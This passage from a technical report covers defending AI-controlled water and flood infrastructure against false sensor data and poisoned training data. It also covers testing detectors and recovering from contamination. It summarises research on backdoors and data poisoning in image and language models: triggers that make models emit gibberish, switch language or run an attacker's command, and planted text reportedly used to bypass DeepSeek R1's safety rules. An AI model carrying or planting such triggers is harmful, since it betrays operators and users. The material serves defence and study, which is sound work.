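| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 4% | About 20 |
| 1 second | 1 | 0.4% | About 200 |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.04% | About 2,000 |

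The write-first rule still applies, so the program must not act on a reading until its batch is on disk. With one-second batches, this delays each reading by half a second on average, which hardly matters for a gate that takes minutes to close. A faster system can write the batch early whenever a decision depends on the latest reading.

A log can also flush without a fixed interval, with each flush covering the records that arrived during the previous one. Arslan's log works this way and reached 83,765 records a second with 64 programs writing at once, and 195,393 with 256. But it ran on a virtual disk that may confirm a flush without performing it, so these figures do not establish how fast the method is on a disk that completes each flush before confirming it.

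Batching need not lose any readings if each sensor keeps its own copy until the logging computer confirms that the batch is safe.

### Readings that never arrive

The log can save only what reaches it, so the search for gaps has to begin at the sensor. The river gauge's signed counter reveals missing messages, but many industrial counters are small and soon start again from zero. OPC Foundation's *SequenceNumber in headers*, part of a standard for exchanging industrial data, handles this with

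(*new* − 1 − *last*) mod 2ᴺ

where *N* is the number of bits in the counter. A 16-bit counter returns to 0 after 65,535. If the last message was number 65,530 and the next is number 3, the result is 8, which is exactly how many are missing. A result below 16,384 means that the message is new, and one above 49,152 means that it is old or a repeat. The receiver ignores anything in between as invalid.

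Under the standard, receivers should discard the last number after a long silence, because the sender may have restarted from 0. This gets the data flowing again, but the receiver can no longer work out how many messages it missed, and it may accept old ones if it has no other protection against replays. The logging computer should therefore save the last number before the receiver discards it. The river gauge's six-byte counter avoids this problem as long as it keeps its value through power cuts, since at one message a second it would take millions of years to run out.

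Sparkplug, another industrial format, has only 256 sequence numbers, so a loss of exactly 256 messages in a row leaves no gap in the count. At one message a second, a loss that long lasts a little over four minutes. According to Litmus' *Sparkplug Data*, the counter advances only when the device sends something, so a reading it took but never sent leaves no gap either. A device should therefore number its readings when it takes them.

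Some receivers make the loss worse by discarding messages that did arrive. Chariot's documentation describes software that holds messages arriving out of order while it waits for the missing one. If the missing message doesn't come in time, the software discards the ones it was holding, and their history is lost. Saving every message on arrival, before sorting, avoids this.

A counter reveals a gap only when the next message arrives, so the logging computer also has to check for overdue readings. For each batch, it can record how many readings it expected, how many arrived and which sensors sent nothing. Sensors that report only when a value changes should also send a regular message to show they are working. Otherwise, a broken sensor will look like one whose value hasn't changed.

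During a network outage, the gauge can store its readings and send them later. A day of one-minute messages takes up only 127 kilobytes. But the receiver's normal checks would reject these messages because they are more than two minutes old and their message numbers may be lower than the latest one accepted. The receiver therefore needs a second route for late data. It keeps a list of missing message numbers, accepts each missing message once if its signature is valid, and adds the reading to the log without using it for live decisions. The sender should mark such data as late. *MQTT Sparkplug B Store & Forward*, a post on a user forum, describes a receiver that did not process stored readings, probably because they lacked this mark.

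Clock errors can look like missing data or hide it. NIST suggests a separate, authoritative time source for equipment that cannot keep reliable time. The log should store the arrival time next to the device's timestamp and record any difference without changing the original. For a gauge that reports every minute, comparing the counter with the timestamps helps distinguish clock errors from missing data.

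| Counter | Device timestamps | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Skips 30 numbers | 31 minutes apart | Lost or withheld readings |
| No gap | 31 minutes apart | The clock jumped forward, or the gauge stopped measuring |
| Skips 30 numbers | One minute apart | Lost readings, and a clock that someone or something set back |
| Starts again from 0 | Any | A restart without saved memory, or a different device |

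In the second case, the arrival times settle the matter: if the messages arrived a minute apart, the clock jumped.

Storing readings in the gauge also makes it harder for a dishonest owner to pass off withheld readings as an outage. If the counter shows that the gauge took 30 readings during the outage, they should arrive once the connection returns. If they never arrive, the owner should explain why, especially if the outages happened at convenient times.

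## Keeping false data out of training

The readings in the flood barrier's log are also the natural data for training its model. A false live reading distorts only the decisions that use it, and the harm ends when someone repairs the gauge. But a false reading in the training data, which is called poisoning, changes how the model treats every later reading. Deleting the false record does not undo this, because the model has already learned from it.

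Suppose the town estimates the weight of the upstream gauge from ten past floods. In each of them the river rose by 1 m upstream, which added 0.5 m to the peak in town. The usual least-squares estimate is

*w* = Σ*xy* / Σ*x*²

where *x* is the rise upstream and *y* its effect in town. This gives 5/10, or 0.5. If someone adds one false flood, with a rise of 3 m upstream and no effect in town, the estimate drops to 5/19, or 0.26. The next time the river rises by 2 m upstream, the model predicts a peak 0.47 m too low, even though every live reading is correct and passes every check.

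### Changed labels, hidden triggers and slow contamination

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "normal" or "attack" for an hour of readings from a water tank. If someone changes "attack" to "normal", a detector trained on the record learns to treat that attack as normal. The hash should cover the labels as well as the readings, because a hash of the readings alone still matches after a label is changed.

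A backdoor makes a model go wrong only when a particular mark appears in its input. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, planted one in a small program that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The program then read 9.8 per cent of other digits with a patch as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without a patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The program almost never read digits without a patch as 7, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the backdoor.

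Correct data strengthens the poison. A simplified version of the researchers' explanation uses two weights, *a* for the digit and *b* for the patch. Every poisoned picture contains both a digit and the patch, so training on these pictures alone requires only that *a* + *b* = 1. One solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, where the patch has no effect. The clean pictures have a digit but no patch, and their labels are correct, so they require *a* = 0, which leaves *b* = 1.

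Adding clean data is an unreliable defence against hidden triggers, although the NSA guidance recommends adding enough to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Any test of a suspicious batch also has to train a model on the full mixture of data, because training on the batch alone can miss a trigger. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones, it answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a message mentioned Michael.

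False data can slowly contaminate a detector that retrains on its own recent readings. For example, a detector might accept any water temperature within 2 °C of a stored normal value, and each night move that value a tenth of the way towards the day's average. Someone who keeps the readings 2 °C above the stored value raises that value by 0.2 °C a day, or 6 °C in a month, without triggering an alarm.

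The NSA guidance treats gradual changes as probable natural drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack, so it would classify this attack as drift. To correct drift, it recommends regular retraining on the latest data, and that retraining lets the attack continue. A better protection is to limit how far the stored value can move between comparisons with a reference instrument. If the limit is 1 °C, false readings can end up at most 3 °C from the original normal value. Water warms by more than that in spring, so the detector should store the difference from the seasonal average instead of the temperature. Waiting a month before training on new readings also helps by giving staff time to discover faults.

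### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

Operators often train on data that others have collected. Many image datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files, so the publisher provides a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that a picture can change between listing and download. Web domains expire, and whoever buys an expired domain can choose what later users download from it.

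At the time, an attacker could control at least 0.01 per cent of the pictures in any of ten popular datasets for $60 a year. In a dataset of 408 million pictures, that is about 40,000. In a simulation on the researchers' own computers, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. They also bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

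Wikipedia had a different weakness because it publishes copies of all its articles twice a month and saved them in a predictable order. Someone could make a false edit just before an article was saved, and the copy would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it from the website minutes later. Without accounting for bans or limits on the number of edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could affect 6.5 per cent of English articles.

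Saving Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90 per cent of them, because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to remove vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections made in the meantime. Neither method catches an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

When a dataset is distributed as a list of image addresses, the defence is for its publisher to include a hash of every picture. The download program hashes what it receives and discards anything that does not match. This stops all later substitution, as long as the program makes the comparison. Two older datasets of faces already came with hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets added hashes.

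Hash checks also reject files that have changed harmlessly. Of 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the original hash. Websites often resize or recompress pictures, so requiring an exact match would have discarded most of the dataset. A "perceptual" hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match it. Storing the files themselves is better where the law and the budget allow. A town that trains a model on a public archive of river levels can easily do this.

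A hash cannot help if the data was already false when the publisher hashed it. The NSA guidance acknowledges that data collected directly from the web has no trusted original to compare with, and suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder but also excludes correct information that only one site has.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

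Language models learn from billions of web pages, more than anyone can read, so some poisoned pages may always get through. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, which would require an impractical number of documents for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data.

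Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Larger models received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers added poisoned documents to train the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

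Gibberish is easy for a model to learn and does limited harm. The study also did not test whether the trigger would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A similar trigger, which made a model switch to German, weakened only slowly with further training on clean data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, running an attacker's command. They trained three models from scratch on text of which 0.1 per cent was poisoned, then trained them further, on clean data only, to act as agents that operate a computer. The trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. Given 32 attempts at each request containing the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once for 92.7 per cent of requests, and the two smaller models did so for 51.9 and 13.1 per cent.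 On standard tests of ability, the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones.

However, this does not mean that 250 documents can plant such a command. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent of the text was about 500,000 documents. The smallest amount tested was 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger. In a single training run, the trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of requests.

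The effect does not always grow with model size. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to prefer one company over a competitor. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, but models ten or more times larger kept less than 15 per cent. This effect may behave differently from that of a trigger because clean training affects a model's general preferences but not its response to a trigger that is absent from the clean data.

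Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set, by inserting comments into saved copies of web pages without publishing them. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13 per cent, which is low mainly because most pages have no comment section. On pages that have one, about 4 per cent of comments would reach the training set, assuming that a crawler visits the page. This is the better figure for a defender to plan with.

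Someone may already have done this outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from, and that this text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

In fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data. More clean data did not stop the models from learning the hidden trigger, and the training error did not reveal that they had learned it.

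The share does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. The loss was approximately

Δ = *Cεᵃ*

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. An operator can notice this kind of damage with ordinary tests. A hidden trigger needs far less poison and may leave those tests unchanged.

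### An admission test for sensor data

Sensor data is easier to screen than web text because it has to obey physical laws. Nijsse and colleagues screen training data using the invariants they mined from water plants. They reject a batch if more than 1 per cent of its rows break at least one invariant, so a batch of 1,000 rows can pass with up to ten such rows.

The test is designed for plants that want to train a shared attack detector without showing each other their data. In this arrangement, called federated learning, each plant trains a copy of the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into the shared model. A dishonest plant can train on recordings of an attack as if they were normal operation, and the shared detector then learns to ignore that attack.

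The experiment had ten plants, three of them malicious, and compared seven rules for combining updates. The simplest takes the average. Others take the median, drop extreme values, limit the size of each update or compare it with one made from trusted data. Four of the seven rules accepted between 73 and 100 per cent of the updates trained on fabricated data. Honest plants also differ from one another, so a poisoned update does not stand out.

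The table shows how many malicious batches passed the admission test. BATADAL is a simulated city water network, and the other two are the SWaT and WADI testbeds. In the last column, the attacker knew the invariants and changed the readings as little as possible to satisfy them.

| Testbed | Fabricated data | Recorded attacks | Recorded attacks, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 9 invariants | 0 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 38 of 60 |
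| SWaT, 5 invariants | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| WADI, 7 invariants | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| BATADAL, 10 invariants | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The test refused none of the 25 honest batches, but the margin was small. In the worst honest batch, 0.51 per cent of rows broke an invariant, so a limit of 0.5 per cent would have refused it, while a limit of 2 per cent let nearly every adjusted batch through. The ten SWaT "plants" were consecutive stretches of one plant's record, each about six and a half hours long. Real plants differ much more than these stretches do, so the test might refuse honest batches in a real federation.

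With nine invariants, 63 per cent of the adjusted batches still passed, but the test reduced the damage by 78 per cent (95 per cent interval 57 to 97). Adjusting the readings to satisfy the invariants made them less like the real attack, and this alone reduced the damage by 55 per cent. The rest of the reduction came from refusing the batches that failed. With only five invariants, refusing batches added no clear benefit.

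Some adjusted readings were absurd, such as a flow-meter reading of −62 m³ an hour in one batch, which an ordinary range check would have rejected. Operators should therefore run the simple checks on training data as well.

The test cannot detect a plant that trains on genuine data and then tampers with its update, so a federation also needs a rule for combining updates that can handle tampered ones.

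### A loss that the overall score did not show

Damage here means a drop in targeted recall, the share of rows from the targeted attacks that the detector catches. When the coordinator simply averaged the updates, poisoning lowered targeted recall by an average of 11.7 percentage points in the 11 of 20 runs where it fell by at least one point. Over all 20 runs, the detector caught 19.8 per cent of the targeted rows when only honest plants took part, 13.3 per cent after poisoning and 18.6 per cent with the admission test. The detector was therefore poor at finding these attacks even without poisoning.

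The detector's overall F1 score did not fall at all. It was 0.771 with honest plants only and 0.773 after poisoning. The formula shows why:

*F1* = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

where *TP* is the number of attack rows caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of attack rows missed. Suppose a test record contains 10,000 attack rows, and the detector catches 7,000 of them with 1,000 false alarms. F1 is 0.778. If 300 of the rows belong to the targeted attack, a loss of 11.7 points means 35 more missed rows. F1 then falls by only 0.002, and 60 fewer false alarms elsewhere would more than make up for it. The operator should therefore measure recall separately for each type of attack.

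### Why spliced genuine data passes

Nijsse and colleagues tested what the invariants would miss by cutting batches of 1,000 genuine rows into twelve pieces and rearranging the pieces. Within each piece, the pumps, flows and tank levels still agree because the readings are real. An invariant can break only at the eleven joins, for example if a tank seems to gain half a metre in five seconds. Most joins broke no invariant, and on average between 0.12 and 0.36 per cent of rows failed, well below the limit.

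Someone could train a detector on a false sequence of events, or repeat the data from one quiet night until the model treats every busy morning as abnormal. Signed counters and timestamps would expose both. The training program should therefore check the device signatures and the order of the messages before it tests the data against physics.

### What the zero-knowledge proof covers

A plant that keeps its readings private could simply claim that they passed the admission test. A zero-knowledge proof lets it show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The procedure of Nijsse and colleagues works as follows:

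1. The plant puts 1,024 rows into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the coordinator, so it can no longer change them unnoticed.
2. The coordinator sends an unpredictable number, which selects 32 of the rows.
3. The plant proves that these rows belong to the tree and that at most one of them breaks an invariant.
4. The coordinator checks the proof and excludes the plant from that round of training if it fails.

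Making the proof takes 12 seconds on a laptop, and checking it takes 0.29 seconds. The method accepted 98.5 per cent of honest batches and caught 99.8 per cent of crude attacks, in which more than a fifth of the rows broke an invariant.

The proof is much less strict than the full test because it examines only 32 rows. If 2 per cent of the rows in a batch break an invariant, the full test refuses the batch. The chance that a random sample of 32 contains at most one such row is

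0.98³² + 32 × 0.02 × 0.98³¹ = 0.87

so the batch would usually pass. Even with 5 per cent of bad rows, it would pass about half the time.

The proof also doesn't show which data the plant used for training. A dishonest plant can put honest readings in the tree, pass the check and send an update trained on something else. Nijsse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. Proving the whole training calculation would solve the problem but currently takes far too much computing. A more practical option is to pick some rounds at random, have the plant reveal its data to an auditor and repeat the training. In the meantime, the coordinator can compare each update with one made from trusted data. This comparison limited the loss in targeted recall to between 1.4 and 2.0 points.

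The proof also does not show that the readings came from real sensors. A plant could invent numbers that satisfy every equation. To prevent this, the proof would have to cover the devices' signatures too, which would make it larger and slower.

A town that trains only on its own data needs none of this cryptography. It can run the admission test directly on its database.

### Recovering from poisoned data

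If poisoned data gets through, recovery depends on records made before anyone knew about it. The decision log already identifies each model by the hashes of its file, program and settings. The operator should also store the hashes of the model's training dataset and of any earlier model it started from. Banerjee and Aarne likewise call for auditable records of what data a model used and where that data came from. The NSA guidance recommends that whoever changes data sign the new version. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run, and aborting the run and auditing the database if the check fails.

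Cleaning and averaging produce new files with different hashes, so the dataset's hash is not enough to find one bad reading. Each processing step has to record the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The operator can then follow a reading from the log to the hourly averages, the dataset and the model.

Suppose the town learns on 1 June that someone changed the river gauge's settings on 10 April, so that it has read 20 cm too low ever since.

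| Model | Training data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A, built on 1 April | River readings up to 31 March | Restore |
| B, built on 1 May | River readings up to 30 April | Withdraw |
| C, built on 15 May | Started from model B, then learned from rain data only | Withdraw |
| D, built on 1 May | Upstream gauge only | Keep |

Searching model C's dataset for the bad readings would find nothing, because model C inherited the error from model B. The search therefore has to trace the error through models as well as data, and should include models that learned from another model's predictions.

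The recovery then goes as follows:

1. Stop automatic retraining, withdraw the affected models and switch to the fallback rule.
2. Establish the earliest date on which the contamination could have begun.
3. Trace every dataset and model that depends on data from after that date.
4. Restore the last snapshot from before it, and compare its hash with a checkpoint held by someone else.
5. Correct or remove the suspect readings, and retrain from the clean snapshot.
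6. Retest the new model, and review the decisions that the old one influenced.

Giving a poisoned model extra clean data is not a reliable substitute for retraining it. Clean training only slowly weakened the trigger that Souly and colleagues planted, and the one Hu and colleagues planted survived all the later stages. Graf and colleagues warn that removing poison from a language model may require training it again from scratch. For a small flood model, full retraining takes little compute.

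The retest needs data that the same person could not have altered, because a poisoned model would score well on test floods that also came from the faulty gauge. The retest should include the poisoned cases with their correct labels, and a separate score for each type of attack or flood. Running the old and new models on the same inputs also helps, because the cases where they disagree most indicate what the poison changed. Tests on ordinary data can't rule out a hidden trigger that the operator suspects but can't identify, and only returning to a clean snapshot offers real protection against it.

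Old snapshots must still exist when someone finds the problem. An operator who retrains a detector every night and keeps only the last 30 versions has no clean one left if the contamination began 40 days ago. The operator should also keep one version a month for at least as long as a slow drift could go unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne describe an invented case in which a company discovers after nine months that its coding model has been adding security flaws. By then, the model's code is in so much software that governments and companies can't tell which parts are safe and have to rewrite years of work.

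## Testing the protections and judging whether they are enough

Spare sensors, checkpoints and old snapshots can fail the first time someone needs them, so an operator should test them beforehand. The operator can run a second copy of the control program on live data, with the copy's commands disconnected from the pumps and gates.

### Five tests and a control

1. Inject ordinary faults, such as a frozen value, a wrong unit, a slow drift, a clock that is an hour off and a lost connection.
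2. Replay recorded attacks.
3. Give someone the limits and equations, and have them look for the largest false reading that raises no alarm.
4. Alter, delete and interrupt the record.
5. Declare the current model poisoned and restore an older one.

Testing starts with ordinary faults because a system that misses a broken wire will not stop an attacker. The tester tries each fault at several sizes to find the smallest one that the checks detect. The tester also has to choose where to insert the false data. Typing a false river level into the database skips the signature and counter checks. Feeding a false voltage into the gauge tests everything after the sensor. Lifting an underwater pressure gauge by 20 cm tests the sensor as well, because the sensor itself then produces a reading that is 20 cm too low.

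Few operators have recordings of attacks on their own plant. Public datasets contain many attacks, and *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists 50 attack scenarios in the test data of one such dataset, HAI. But a detector built for different sensors can't use another plant's readings. The tester can instead copy an attack's method, for example by freezing the level reading for ten minutes in the operator's own clean data. The edited data still leaves out the plant's response. In a real attack, a false level reading makes the controller change the pumps, which changes the true flows. A simulation includes that response. BATADAL, as Nijsse and colleagues describe it, simulates a city network of seven tanks, 11 pumps and 43 pipes in EPANET, a program that calculates flows and pressures in water pipes. An operator can build a similar model of its own plant.

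The informed tester should get all the information a former employee might remember and access to as many sensors as the operator thinks an attacker could reach. For a learned detector, the tester has to search for attacks against the finished version.

The record needs its own tests, on a copy of the log. The table uses the flood barrier as an example.

| What the tester does | What should happen |
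|---|---|
| Changes an old reading and recomputes the chain | The result does not match the witnesses' checkpoint |
| Deletes records that the last checkpoint covers | The log is shorter than the checkpoint states |
| Sends different versions to different witnesses | At most one version gets enough signatures |
| Stops the computer between a decision and its save | No command reaches the motor |
| Fills the disk | The gate still closes, and a gap record appears |

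Someone who did not build the system should rehearse the recovery using only the written instructions. The rehearsal tends to reveal simple problems, such as a missing password or an old model that no longer runs on the current software.

If the tests find no problems, the protections may work, or the tests may be unable to reveal failures. To find out which, the tester adds a control with a known weakness. For example, the tester switches off the check that compares a tank's level with its flows, then freezes the level reading. The test must now report that the protections missed the false reading. If it reports a detection, it may be counting an old alarm, or the false data may never have reached the program. Shaw's outside checker passed a control of this kind when it found the decisions that a deliberately weakened database had lost. In another control, the tester injects no false data.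 If an alarm still sounds, an alarm during the real test may have been unrelated to the injected data.

### What to measure

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of attacks detected | *d*/*n*, where *d* of *n* attacks raise an alarm in time to prevent harm |
| False alarms per day | *a*/*T*, where *a* is the number of separate alarms in *T* days of normal operation |
| Time to detection | time of the first alarm − time the attack or fault began |
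| Greatest undetected deviation | largest gap between the reported and the true value in any trial without an alarm |
| Share of decisions with a complete record | *c*/*m*, where *m* is the number of decisions on a list outside the log, and *c* of them have a complete record |
| Time to restore | time a verified model is running − time the operator withdrew the old one |

The operator should set a limit for each measure before the tests begin, because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The limits depend on the plant. If a tank can overflow an hour after its level reading freezes and staff need 30 minutes to respond, an alarm 40 minutes after the freeze is too late.

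Small numbers of trials are weaker evidence than they seem. A check that catches only 86 per cent of attacks has about a one in 20 chance of catching all 20 attacks in a test. A system that averages three false alarms a week will have none in about one week in 20. Test reports should also give results separately for each type of attack, since an overall score can hide a large loss on one type, as it did in the poisoning experiments.

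The greatest undetected deviation is the most useful of these measures for judging protection against a deliberate attacker, but suppliers seldom publish it. It is given in units such as metres or degrees, so an engineer can compare it directly with a physical limit, such as the height of a tank wall. It must be stated for a fixed period, because small errors can add up over time.

### How random alarms get high scores

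Suppliers and researchers more often quote an F1 score on SWaT or WADI. Many of these scores use point adjustment, which counts an entire attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it. In a simplified form of the formula in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), the adjusted score is

2*T* / (2*T* + *FP* + *M*)

where *T* is the total length of the attacks with at least one flag, *M* the total length of those with none, and *FP* the number of false flags.

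Suppose a day of data contains ten attacks of 1,000 seconds each and 76,400 normal seconds, and a detector flags 0.5 per cent of all seconds at random. It flags about 50 attack seconds and 382 normal ones, so its ordinary F1 is 0.01. But each attack has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one flag, so *T* is usually 10,000 and the adjusted score is 0.98.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) tried this on real data. The table compares random scores with those of the study's best detector, which uses a separate model for each sensor.

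| Measure | SWaT, random | SWaT, best detector | WADI, random | WADI, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.089 | 0.453 | 0.109 | 0.354 |
| F1 with point adjustment | 0.917 | 0.869 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Composite F1 | 0.122 | 0.695 | 0.132 | 0.530 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat the best detector on both datasets. The other rows also overstate performance in use, because each alarm threshold was set using the correct answers for the test data, which an operator does not have.

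Point adjustment is sensible in that one alarm is often enough for an operator to investigate and find the rest of the attack. But it counts one second flagged by luck as 1,000 correct ones, which makes 382 false flags look negligible. The composite score in the last row avoids this by combining the share of attacks detected with the share of flagged moments that were part of an attack. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends this score where a warning at any time during the attack is enough. Where speed matters, the same survey describes a version of point adjustment that counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes within the attack's first *k* time steps.

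The practice has outlived the criticism. *DARTs* (2025) used point adjustment for all its results, including those on SWaT and WADI.

Newer measures are better but can still mislead if researchers run a detector several times and report only the best run. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested this with random alarms on 250 recordings, each containing one anomaly. Random alarms counted as competitive if they reached 90 per cent of the best score among six real detectors. Under the affiliation F1 measure, a single random attempt was competitive on 11 per cent of the recordings, the best of ten on 60 per cent and the best of 41 on 98 per cent. For measures based on precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalous moments found), the figures were about 2, 5 and 8 per cent. Anomalies made up only 0.34 per cent of a typical recording, so nearly all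 random alarms were wrong however many attempts Lyu made. A buyer should ask how many runs a supplier made and to see the results of all of them.

A detector can also score attacks higher than normal operation most of the time and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, combined each detector's residuals into a single score and set the alarm limit so that 1 per cent of the normal training data exceeded it. In the normal parts of SWaT's later test data, four detectors exceeded the limit 78 to 80 per cent of the time, or about 19 hours a day. A fifth exceeded it 1.3 per cent of the time. Yet three of the four noisy detectors had respectable AUCs, between 0.81 and 0.85. AUC is the probability that a random moment during an attack scores higher than a random normal one, so it doesn't depend on the alarm limit.

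Recalibrating on recent data improved AUC in only four of 15 combinations of detector and dataset and reduced it in the other 11. For the quiet fifth detector on SWaT, AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518, barely better than chance. Recent data can include the attack itself. The operator should therefore repeat the attack tests and recount the false alarms after every recalibration.

The test data also has faults. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists SWaT among popular datasets with problems such as wrong labels and trivially easy anomalies. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that only looks for extreme values in single features is competitive with the leading deep-learning methods on current benchmarks. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues, 2024)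 proposes a similar check as a minimum standard, flagging any value outside the range seen in normal operation. A learned detector isn't worth buying unless it does better than this check, which an operator can run on its own data in an afternoon.

### A water plant from inputs to judgement

In a hypothetical water plant, one pump fills a tank and another adds chlorine to the water on its way to the town. A learned model sets both pumps once a minute. The model's targets are a tank level of 3.0 m and 0.5 mg of chlorine per litre. The tank has a floor area of 100 m² and overflows at 3.6 m, and the plant's limits for chlorine are 0.3 to 1.0 mg per litre.

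All the sensors sign and number their messages. The engineer ranks the inputs and chooses further checks.

| Rank | Input | False sources needed to do harm | Possible harm | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chlorine sensor | 1 | Poorly disinfected water | Comparison with the dose |
| 2 | Tank level | 1 | Overflow or an empty tank | Water balance; a technician's reading every eight hours |
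| 3 | Flow meters | 2, together with the level | A false level goes unnoticed for longer | Comparison with pump speed |
| 4 | Demand forecast | Not enough alone | The tank fills too early or too late | Range; comparison with past demand |

The water balance uses a cumulative sum with an allowance of 1 mm per reading and a threshold of 20 mm. The sensor takes 480 readings in the eight hours between the technician's visits, so an informed attacker can hide an error of 20 + 480 × 1 = 500 mm. If the reported level is too low by that much, the model fills the tank to 3.5 m, 10 cm below the overflow level. If the technician misses one visit, the hidden error can reach 980 mm and the tank overflows. The plant therefore installs a float switch that stops the pump at 3.5 m.

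The chlorine check is weaker. In clean records, impurities in the water used up 0.3 to 0.6 mg of chlorine per litre, so the check accepts any reading that is below the dose by that much. Suppose the water is using up 0.6 mg, so a dose of 1.1 mg is needed to leave the target of 0.5 mg. If an attacker sends readings that are only 0.3 mg below the dose, the model lowers the dose to 0.8 mg, where the reading is 0.5 mg. The check raises no alarm, even though the water now contains only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 mg, which is below the plant's minimum.

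A fixed rule outside the model can prevent this by keeping the dose at or above 0.9 mg, which leaves at least 0.3 mg in the water. On days when the water uses up only 0.3 mg, 0.6 mg will remain, which is slightly more than the target but well within the limits.

Based on clean records, the engineer expects 0.8 false alarms a day, or 24 in 30 days. The water balance accounts for 0.2 a day, the chlorine check for 0.4 and missing data for 0.2. The plant ran the tests before adding the float switch and the minimum dose, and got the following results.

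| Measure | Limit | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults detected | 95% | 57 of 60 (95%) | Yes |
| Attacks detected | 90% | 17 of 20 (85%); all three misses involved chlorine | No |
| False alarms per day | 1 | 26 in 30 days (0.9) | Yes |
| Time to detect a level drifting by 2 mm a minute | 30 minutes | 21 minutes | Yes |
| Greatest undetected deviation, level, over eight hours | 600 mm | 500 mm | Yes |
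| Greatest undetected deviation, chlorine | 0.2 mg per litre | 0.3 mg per litre | No |
| Decisions with a complete record | 100% | 1,438 of 1,440 | No |
| Time to restore | 4 hours | 6 hours | No |

In the control, with the water balance switched off, the test correctly reported that it had missed a frozen level.

The four failures need different responses. Two records are missing because the program sent commands before it had saved the decision. The plant has to correct this and repeat the test before the model controls anything, because the same fault could hide the cause of an accident. Fixing the slow recovery can wait a few weeks, since the staff can run both pumps by hand for a day. The minimum dose protects against the chlorine attacks only while the water uses up no more than 0.6 mg. After heavy rain, dirty river water might use up 0.9 mg, so a dose of 0.9 mg would leave no chlorine,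 and a false reading could hide its absence.

The engineer therefore lets the model control the tank once the float switch is in place and the record test succeeds. The model may also set the chlorine dose in dry weather, above the fixed minimum. After heavy rain, staff measure the chlorine by hand every hour and set the dose themselves, until the plant has a second chlorine sensor of a different type. An average of the eight results would not have helped the engineer decide this.

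### What official guidance and law require

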